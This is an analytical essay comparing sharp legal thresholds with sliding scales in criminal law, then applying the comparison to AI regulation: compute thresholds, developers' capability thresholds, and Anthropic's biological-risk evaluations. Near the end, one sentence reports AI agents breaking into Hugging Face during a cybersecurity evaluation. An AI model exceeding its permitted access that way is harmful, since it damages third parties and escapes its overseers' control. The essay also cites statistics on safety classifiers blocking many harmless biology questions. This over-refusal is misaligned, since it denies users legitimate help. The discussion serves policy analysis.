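The first premise seems intuitive, but it conflicts with the common view that the difference between right and wrong is important. Someone who uses just enough force to defend himself does nothing wrong, while someone who uses slightly more acts wrongly. If that difference matters as much as most people think, the two may deserve very different treatment even though they did nearly the same thing.

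Segev, a professor of criminal law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends the premise by giving up the sharp distinction between right and wrong. Suppose that a well-off person would do the most good by giving $1,000 a month to people in need, and that giving $990 would be almost as good. If only the best action is right, giving $990 is wrong, and so is giving nothing. Segev would instead rank the three actions and say how much better each is than the next, without calling any of them right or wrong. He acknowledges that this view is radical and unpopular. A reader who rejects it has less reason to accept the argument for smooth law.

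Even on a view like Kolber's, some sharp jumps in punishment may be justified. Two drivers go home equally drunk, and one hits and kills a skateboarder. Many people think the driver who killed someone did something much worse, though the only difference was luck. Kolber replies that harm is also a matter of degree, since the driver would deserve less punishment for hitting a dog and even less for hitting a street sign. Segev answers that almost identical conduct would still deserve very different treatment. He adds that common moral prohibitions, such as the one on killing people intentionally, also draw sharp distinctions.

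These examples give little support to numerical thresholds. Death and intention may make a large moral difference, but reaching 500 grams of cocaine or a blood alcohol level of 0.08% makes no comparable difference.

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, defend either/or decisions on other grounds, using an example adapted from *Bush v. Canfield*, an American contract case of 1818. A buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for cotton and pays $5,000 in advance. The market price of the cotton then falls to $7,000, and the seller fails to deliver it. The buyer wants his $5,000 back. The seller offers $2,000, because the buyer would have lost $3,000 if the cotton had arrived. Both have a good argument, and they might well settle for $3,500. But most people who think about the case believe that the right answer is either $5,000 or $2,000, even if they can't say which.

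Katz and Sandroni explain this by arguing that people can't rank the cases in the middle. Their example comes from *Vagueness in Law* (2000), by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park are a borderline crowd, and so are six angry people packed together outside a government building. A seventh person makes the small group more of a crowd than it was, but not clearly more of one than the thousand in the park. If both groups had been at the same point on a single scale, one more person would have put the small group ahead. There is no such scale, so a court can't find that a gathering is 60% of a crowd and impose 60% of the penalty.

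This argument is persuasive about self-defence or recklessness, where a court has to weigh many unlike things, but drug weights and blood alcohol levels are already single numbers that anyone can rank. A defender of either/or decisions could reply that a dealer's blame also depends on his role, his use of violence and many other factors that no formula combines. But a cutoff in grams ignores those factors just as a sliding scale does, and it adds a jump in the sentence. The argument helps to explain why courts find people either guilty or not guilty, but it gives less support to a rule that raises the minimum sentence from nothing to five years at one particular gram.

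### What a sliding scale costs

It is usually easier to establish whether someone crossed a line than how far past it they went. Kolber concedes this, and the cocaine scale shows how the difficulty could arise. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises a mandatory minimum. Under present law the jury only has to decide whether the weight reached 500 grams or 5 kilograms. On the scale from 500 grams, 2,300 grams would carry 81 more days than 2,200, so the defence would have a reason to contest the weight of every package. Congress could reduce such disputes by using steps of 100 or 200 grams, still far smaller than the present ones.

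Another problem is that some punishments don't come in small amounts. The difference between no nights in prison and one is much greater than the difference between 999 and 1,000. Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, agrees that smooth law would be better but doubts how far legislators can achieve it. Under American law, someone with a felony conviction may lose access to jobs, housing and public benefits for years after leaving prison, and may face the same restrictions whether the crime was drug possession or violent assault. Even if Congress matched every prison term precisely to the crime, the law would still treat people with a felony record much more harshly than people without one.

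Some of these gaps can be narrowed. Rhode Island lets certain offenders serve their sentences at home with an electronic monitor, for twice as long as they would have spent in prison. Eisenberg reports that everyone eligible since 1989 had accepted this option. Several European countries let some prisoners leave during the day to work or study, which also makes prison less of an all-or-nothing punishment. Eisenberg thinks the gaps will be much harder to narrow in the harsher and more isolated American system.

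Kolber also concedes that mandatory sentences can give people clearer notice of the penalty and may reduce racial bias by limiting judges' discretion. These are good objections to smoothing the law by giving judges more discretion, but they hardly apply to smoothing it with a published formula. A dealer could look up the minimum for 2,750 grams as easily as he can now, and a judge would have no more power to lower it.

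Removing one jump can create problems elsewhere. According to the editors' *Introduction* to a 2021 journal issue on legal discontinuity, Julie Roin examined how American states tax people who move between them and found that the changes that would fix the existing distortions would produce new ones.

Segev's main objection is to the second premise, that the law should usually track morality. He argues that the same moral concerns are on both sides, whereas supporters of smooth law tend to put justice on their own side and practical concerns on the other. If a crude speed limit prevents more crashes than a careful inquiry into each driver's blame, it spares more innocent people from suffering they don't deserve. The money saved on such inquiries might also prevent suffering elsewhere. If the crude law does better overall, choosing it isn't an error, although punishing some drivers too much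 is still morally bad. In *Should Law Track Morality?*, Segev goes further and concludes that an action's moral status has no necessary relation to its legal status.

He thinks nobody has the evidence to say whether the law in general is too smooth or too bumpy, and he considers the two equally likely. That seems right about the law as a whole, but the evidence can be better for a particular statute. Police laboratories already weigh the cocaine they test, so a sentencing scale with modest steps would require little new information, and it could remove sentencing errors of several years.

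### The driver who is safe at 0.081%

A sliding scale would reduce the penalty for a driver just over the alcohol limit, but it wouldn't justify punishing her at all if she was driving safely. Suppose a woman with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% drives home as well as she does when sober. She has committed a per se offence, but it's hard to say what she has done wrong.

The philosopher Douglas Husak argues in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that the state should not punish people for conduct that isn't wrong. On this view, the fact that drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% are dangerous on average doesn't justify punishing a driver at that level who wasn't dangerous. Husak also doubts, with good reason, that breaking the law is enough to justify punishing her. If breaking a law were always wrong enough to deserve punishment, legislators could make any harmless activity punishable by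 banning it.

Antony Duff, another philosopher of criminal law, answers that people should not exempt themselves from a reasonable safety rule because they trust their own judgement. Many people believe they drive well after a few drinks, and many of them are wrong, partly because alcohol affects the judgement they are relying on. If everyone obeyed the limit only when they felt unsafe, it would protect hardly anyone. A driver who makes an exception for herself claims a privilege she wouldn't want other drivers to have, and other road users can't check whether she deserves it. On this view, she wrongs them even if she is right about her driving.

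Schauer used the minimum driving age to argue that police officers should apply a rule even when it gives the wrong result. Duff's answer instead explains why the driver was wrong to break the rule. But it doesn't cover everyone over the limit. A woman who has two glasses of wine and honestly believes that she is under 0.08% has not exempted herself from the rule, though she may have been careless. The answer also depends on the limit being reasonable, since nobody shows much arrogance by ignoring a rule that has nothing to do with safety. And if the wrong is a kind of arrogance towards other road users, it seems fairly small when the driving is safe. It could justify a fine more easily than jail, so Husak's doubts still count against heavy penalties.

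Segev accepts that some drivers who break a speed limit have done nothing wrong, and that the state may punish them anyway. He compares this to breaking an innocent person's finger when that is the only way to save several lives, which most people would allow. A modest fine is often no worse than a broken finger, and a speed limit that applies to everyone may save many lives. The comparison weakens as the penalty grows, and it won't persuade a retributivist who thinks punishing the innocent is always wrong.

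### Judging each case on its facts

Legislators could also avoid convicting safe drivers by dropping the number and having courts decide whether each driver was fit to drive. Endicott has defended vague laws of this sort. He argues that precision can be a failure of the rule of law, as lawyers often consider vagueness to be. The rule of law is supposed to protect people from arbitrary treatment, and a precise rule may treat people differently for reasons that have little to do with the law's purpose.

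A numerical threshold would fit child neglect badly. Suppose legislators made it a crime to leave a child under twelve alone for more than 30 minutes. A mother who left a sensible eleven-year-old for 35 minutes to go to the shops would be guilty, while a father could legally leave a toddler beside a pond for 20 minutes. A law against leaving children in a way that is likely to harm them fits much better, and most parents know roughly what it requires. The danger depends on the child's age and temperament, the place, the length of time and who is nearby, and as with the crowd in Hyde Park, nobody can add these up on one scale.

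But a vague standard can be as bumpy as a number. Kolber illustrates this with the insanity defence. Under a nineteenth-century English rule, the defence depends on whether the defendant knew the act was wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, it depends on whether the defendant had "substantial capacity" to appreciate this. The newer test may put the line in a better place, but under either test a defendant who narrowly qualifies goes unpunished, while one who narrowly fails may spend decades in prison.

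Montana's drivers had the same problem under the state's "reasonable and proper" standard. The standard could take account of an empty road and a new car, which a 70 mph limit can't, but a court still had to find Rudy Stanko either guilty or not guilty for driving at 85 mph. For speeding, a numerical limit with a fine that rises gradually would give drivers more warning and a smaller penalty for going just over it. A vague standard is more useful for offences like child neglect, where no single measurement comes close to capturing what matters.

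### How much follows from crossing the line

Kolber accepts some thresholds, because the state should ignore trivial wrongs and punishment therefore has to begin somewhere. He also accepts that a jump in punishment may be worth keeping if it prevents biased or inaccurate sentences, but he asks legislators to justify the size of the jump as well as its position. Eisenberg grants that smaller jumps would be fairer where the law can achieve them. Segev rejects any general preference for smooth law but agrees that an undeserved prison sentence is much harder to justify than an undeserved fine. Katz and Sandroni defend either/or verdicts but note that a range of possible sentences already softens such verdicts in criminal law.

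So there is more agreement about what should follow from crossing a threshold than about the threshold itself. A threshold causes less injustice when the penalty for crossing it is small. In Germany, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% normally faces a €500 fine and a one-month driving ban for a first offence. Driving at 0.11% is a crime, however well the person drove. Someone who drove perfectly safely at 0.051% may have a fair complaint, but the penalty is much smaller than the five years in prison that a dealer with 501 grams of cocaine can face.

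A penalty mild enough to be fair to the safest driver over the limit may not deter the most dangerous one. Legislators can deal with this by starting with a low penalty and increasing it as the measured quantity rises. This works only to the extent that the quantity tracks the danger. If it tracks danger badly, a steeper scale will punish the wrong people more harshly.

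## The case for training compute as the trigger in AI law

Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that training compute tracks danger well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it "only a very crude proxy for risk" but argue that it is the best quantity available for deciding which AI models a regulator should look at first. They think it should be used only to bring a model to the regulator's attention, and that tests of the model should then determine what safeguards it needs.

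*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article, makes much the same case. So does *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, co-wrote all three papers, so they are closer to one position developed over two years than to three independent endorsements. The idea also had early support from Microsoft, which suggested in May 2023 that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate, as Pistillo and colleagues record.

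### What compute offers a regulator

The first claim is that compute rises with capability. A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, and its "loss" measures how bad those predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly regularly as developers use more compute, in patterns called scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. People also rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

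That makes three links between compute and risk, and errors build up along them. Suppose the correlation at each link were 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and each quantity affected only the next one:

**compute to loss (0.8) × loss to capability (0.8) × capability to risk (0.8) ≈ 0.5**

A regulator who ranked models by compute would then do much better than chance but still make many mistakes. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The last link is probably the weakest because, as Heim and Koessler point out, risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

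Measuring what models can do would track risk more closely than measuring training compute, so the case for compute depends heavily on its practical advantages. The most obvious is that a developer can count it. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 13 weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and 100,000 would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

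A training run that uses 10,000 chips for three months has to be planned, so developers also know early how much compute a model will use. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can typically tell that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run, which then takes two to six months. A regulator can therefore learn about a model well before anyone can test it. This matters most for preventing theft. If a developer secures its computers only after tests show that a model is dangerous, someone may already have copied the model.

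Outsiders can, in principle, check a training compute figure. Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer used and for how long, for billing. They could use these records to confirm the rough size of a training run without seeing the model's design or data, whereas checking a claim about capabilities may require access to the model. Erben and colleagues support this kind of check but note its limits. A developer could split the work between several cloud companies or own the data centre. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and EU officials can't easily demand records from them. For now, regulators will mostly have to rely on what developers tell them and look for inconsistencies.

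Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a capability test without making the model much less useful, but cutting training compute generally makes the model weaker. This holds only while training methods stay the same, because a better method can produce the same abilities with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard such improvements as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is a fair description of the developer's motives, but a dangerous model below the threshold poses the same risk to the public whether or not its developer meant to evade the rule.

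The last advantage of a compute threshold is that it exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, somewhat less than Jack Clark's estimates. Few university laboratories or start-ups spend that much on one model. The exemption covers fewer developers as chips improve, though, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Legislators who want to exempt anyone spending less than a fixed sum could avoid this problem by setting the threshold in dollars. But Erben and colleagues note that regulators would then have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments, and that cost estimates are very uncertain.

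### Which duties a crude number can support

Heim and Koessler propose that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, little is lost by making its developer report the training run and test the model, but much more is lost if the developer must restrict what the model can do. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as protection against theft, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they aren't needed. Pistillo and colleagues similarly describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

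Other laws already use numerical thresholds to trigger closer assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates, but the number of users doesn't determine what it has to fix. American environmental officials begin an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigate more thoroughly only if it does.

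Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million per model. Evaluating every model would cost $500 million. If only 30 models exceed a compute threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones, evaluating those 30 would cost $30 million. The law could then require expensive safeguards only for the models found to be dangerous, so the developers of the 21 harmless models would not have to pay for safeguards they don't need. The tenth dangerous model would go untested because it falls below the threshold.

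Tests can correct for a threshold that catches too many models, but not for one that misses models it should catch. Legislators who worry about missed models have to lower the threshold or give someone the power to examine models below it.

Even a good compute filter is irrelevant to many of the harms AI can do. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can. Heim and Koessler want legislators to address such problems through rules that ignore compute, and they don't want negligence or criminal law to depend on a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could still treat high training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen some harm. Indiana's early drink-driving law used blood alcohol readings in a similar way.

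### California's criteria for a good definition

California's SB 53 reflects many of the same preferences. Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, including the 10^26 figure. Under subsection (b), the department must consider whether a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply; how complicated that is to determine; and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The aim is to have definitions that make the answer available earlier, simpler to reach and verifiable by outsiders.

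These are three of the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. The remaining items on the list are thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and others.

No item covers how well a definition separates dangerous models from safe ones, but the question is relevant under subsection (a), which gives the purpose of the definitions. The term "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and the department has to consider evidence relevant to the act's purposes, chiefly managing catastrophic risk.

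A model can remain dangerous after it is no longer at the frontier. If a model in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, it could probably still do so in 2029, when newer models are far more capable. A definition that covers only the most advanced models at any given time would eventually exclude new models with that ability, although they might be cheaper and more widely available by then.

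The criteria in subsection (b) also don't favour compute in particular. A company's revenue last year and the year it was founded are both known before training starts, simple to look up and auditable, yet the founding year has almost nothing to do with danger. Only the purpose in subsection (a) rules out a definition like that. A definition based on capability tests does badly on all three criteria, because someone has to train the model first, the tests are complicated and outsiders need access to run them. Even if tests became much better at predicting harm, the department could recommend replacing compute with them only if it gave the purpose a lot of weight.

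### How the EU softens its threshold

Unlike California's definition, the EU's threshold can be overridden by individual decisions, which can include a model below it or exempt one above it. According to a recital of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, and individual decisions should complement them. Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute strongly predicts risk, so the threshold leaves many errors for individual decisions to correct.

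Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company should estimate the total compute for training a general-purpose model before the main training run begins. If the company plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission therefore starts before that run.

A company that wants to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities carries the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its best argument is that the model will be well behind the leading models, which it can support with benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, with forecasts. It can't argue that planned safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The company must comply with the duties while it waits for an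 answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Early notice makes this argument harder to win. A company that notifies the Commission before training has no model to test, and Erben and colleagues suggest it might have to rely partly on comparisons with existing models. The company's forecast of the new model's capabilities could be wrong, and it has an incentive to keep that forecast modest.

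The Commission can begin designating a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and whether the model handles only text or also other kinds of input and output. Compute is also on the list, but here it is one of several criteria. According to the European Commission's page on Article 52, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has detailed new reasons.

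This gives the EU a way to correct both kinds of error, but staying below its threshold protects a developer less than staying within a speed limit protects a driver. A developer below 10^25 can still be covered, with or without designation, because the Act's basic test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, whatever compute it used. This hardly matters to most small developers, whose models are far from the frontier. It matters more to a company that has found an unusually efficient way to train a very capable model, which is also the kind of company a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

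It is unclear whether any provider has persuaded the Commission to exempt a model above the compute threshold, or whether the Commission has designated one below it. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would help answer both questions. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document, the Commission had lowered the priority of work on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the annex, but the lower priority suggests it is not eager to do so.

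Enforcement in general has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The office must therefore be treating some models as having systemic risk, but those models could have qualified simply by crossing the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

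The Act lets providers argue for an exemption only "exceptionally", and that limit may be hard to keep as more models cross the threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, published with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for AI providers, the drafters assumed that the heavier duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. Most of those models would be well behind the leaders, so exemptions would have to become routine for the class of models under the heavier duties to still fit the Act's definition.

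### The objection to using compute alone

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on advanced AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Newsom objected partly that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They compared thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's measured properties and its effects once in use. They thought compute was the most attractive measure of cost, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures for most purposes.

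Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to make sure of catching the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. But they insist that the first filter must work early and cheaply. A model has no capabilities to test before it is trained and no users before it is released. They think the other measures should usually come later, once a regulator knows the model exists.

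Advice to combine measures is incomplete unless it specifies whether a model must meet every condition or only one. A law that applies only to models that exceed a compute threshold and meet a second condition will catch fewer harmless models than a compute threshold alone, but it will miss more dangerous ones. SB 1047 worked this way, as do the heavier duties in SB 53, which also require revenue above $500 million. Covering models that meet either condition, as the EU's power of designation allows, has the opposite effect. Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models is a reason to accept either condition, but the heavier duties in SB 53, which he signed a year later, apply only when both thresholds are met.

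Other critics doubt that compute should serve even as a first filter. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argued that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in where thresholds are set. Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific basis.

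Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation between capability and compute in the main training run has weakened. They think the EU's threshold of 10^25 catches too many older models, and they would raise it to 10^26 and use it to find the 10 or 20 most advanced models. This justification for the number is partly administrative, because the right threshold then depends on how many models officials have time to examine.

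They answer that the Commission can designate small but capable models. This is reasonable for the EU, provided the Commission notices such models and is willing to act. It doesn't help in California, where nobody can bring a model below 10^26 under the act without changing the law.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about models below the threshold. A compute filter gives officials some warning if dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, but none if a small model can develop them first. Any warning is useful only if officials act on it before smaller models catch up.

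## The case for measuring what a model can do

A small model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside a law based only on the number of training operations. If legislators fear dangerous abilities, the obvious alternative is to make developers test for them. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. It is more directly related to the danger than training compute is, because it concerns what the model can do.

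The largest developers set capability thresholds for themselves before any law required them. Their frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts by describing a threat, such as a science graduate using a model to produce a known pathogen. It then sets a threshold, which is how capable a model would have to be to make that threat serious. Its staff test each new model and judge whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards listed in its framework.

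Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

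At CB-1, Anthropic promises to run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It also promises to vet users who need an exemption, pay people who find ways around the safeguards, and protect the model from theft. At CB-2 it would extend these protections to a wider range of biological work and advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats early.

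OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and pairs them with early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

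None of these biological thresholds is a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling one in 10,000 novices or all of them. Anthropic's word "significantly" is open to the same range of readings. In the terms used for speed limits, a capability threshold is mostly a standard rather than a rule.

Developers use numbers at the next stage, when they test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, gives the scores Anthropic would consider notable on three automated tests related to CB-1.

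| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that pass a supplier's security screening and still work | Success for all 10 pathogens with at least one method | Success for 1 of 10 |

Anthropic considered these results inconclusive. It judged that the model "may" cross CB-1 and applied the safeguards as though it did.

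### How much harm, and how likely

A capability threshold is still a proxy for risk, because the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which limits risk directly, for example by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of damage.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most one deadly biological attack every 200 years, or 0.005 a year, and 200 people a year would seriously attempt one. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A new model raises that to 5 in 100,000:

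**200 attempts × 5/100,000 = 0.01 attacks a year**

If 200 people would try, the expected number is 0.01, twice the limit of 0.005. If only 50 would try, it is 0.0025, half the limit, though the model is just as capable. Safeguards that deny the model's help to 160 of the 200 would lower the expected number to 0.0036, so the developer could release the model.

A risk threshold accounts for all this, so it is the more principled choice. But nobody knows how many people would try or how often they would succeed, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide what to do with a model. They add that regulators are more legitimate judges of acceptable risk than companies.

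California's SB 53 puts a number on the severity of harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but describes its probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk". One developer might consider a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year material, while another might draw the line at 1 in 100. A court could count the deaths after a disaster, but a developer has to estimate the risk beforehand, and the figure of 50 is little help in deciding what probability is too high.

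SB 53's figure sets a lower bar for harm than some of the companies' own thresholds. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so a weapon that killed 60 would be far below the scale Anthropic has in mind for CB-2, but it would still be a catastrophe under SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definition to a separate compliance framework.

### Two decisions about biology

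Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

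In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were microbiologists who did not. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from teams with a specialist, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

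That result is uncomfortably close to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because the model rarely produced new ideas, its plans were overconfident, and it made errors that only an expert would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. A plant pathologist with a doctorate is also far from being one of a few hundred world-leading experts. The decision seems reasonable, but it required weighing different kinds of evidence, and another careful group could have weighed them differently.

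Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is open to approved organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings from a later exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

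Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of these documents, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair because the estimate of working days saved had risen by almost 80% in seven weeks, and nothing in the policy indicates whether 25 days, or 50, would be too many. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

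Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, although it judged all of them to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the same practice with the earlier Mythos 5. It proposed adding official warning levels between the two thresholds, each based on whether models were removing a particular obstacle to making a weapon. Kolber's argument for smoother punishment applies here too, because less depends on one doubtful judgement if safeguards increase in several small steps.

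Strong safeguards can also hinder harmless use when the judgement behind them is too cautious. Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when its classifiers detected a risky biology question, but ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results often triggered them too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85%. Outside testers still see the problem. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which regularly puts 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers, found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% in October to 57% in early November.

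### A trial with 153 novices

CB-1 depends on whether a model significantly helps people with basic training. The most direct way to find out is to give a model to some of these people and compare them with others who don't have one. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers preregistered their plan, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

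Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the difference means very little. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and even that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

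The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. By a standard calculation, four successes against five are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. If a threshold were set at doubling a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have settled whether those models had crossed it. Settling that would take a trial with many more people, because so few complete the whole process.

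The study also tested only the laboratory work. Someone planning an attack would have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials and avoid detection, and a model might help more or less with those steps than with the laboratory work. The models tested are now about a year and a half old, and the result doesn't transfer to Mythos 5.2. It does give a reason to distrust written tests, a common kind of evidence. Models were already beating experts on written biology tests when these novices gained so little from them in the laboratory, so a score of 0.58 against the experts' 0.221 may overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

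Trials like this are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the laboratory work ended, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. Developers have to base most decisions on quicker, less direct tests.

### Predicting the result and proving it

Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but they can test the model only once it exists. By then, someone may already have stolen a copy, or the company's own staff may be using it. Testing can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

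Outsiders also cannot work out from the published thresholds which results would count as crossing them. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests it will use to decide. The company also issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel weapons, according to its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had good reasons to revise the threshold, since the technology is changing quickly, but Fuller's King Rex failed partly because he changed his rules too often for anyone to follow them.

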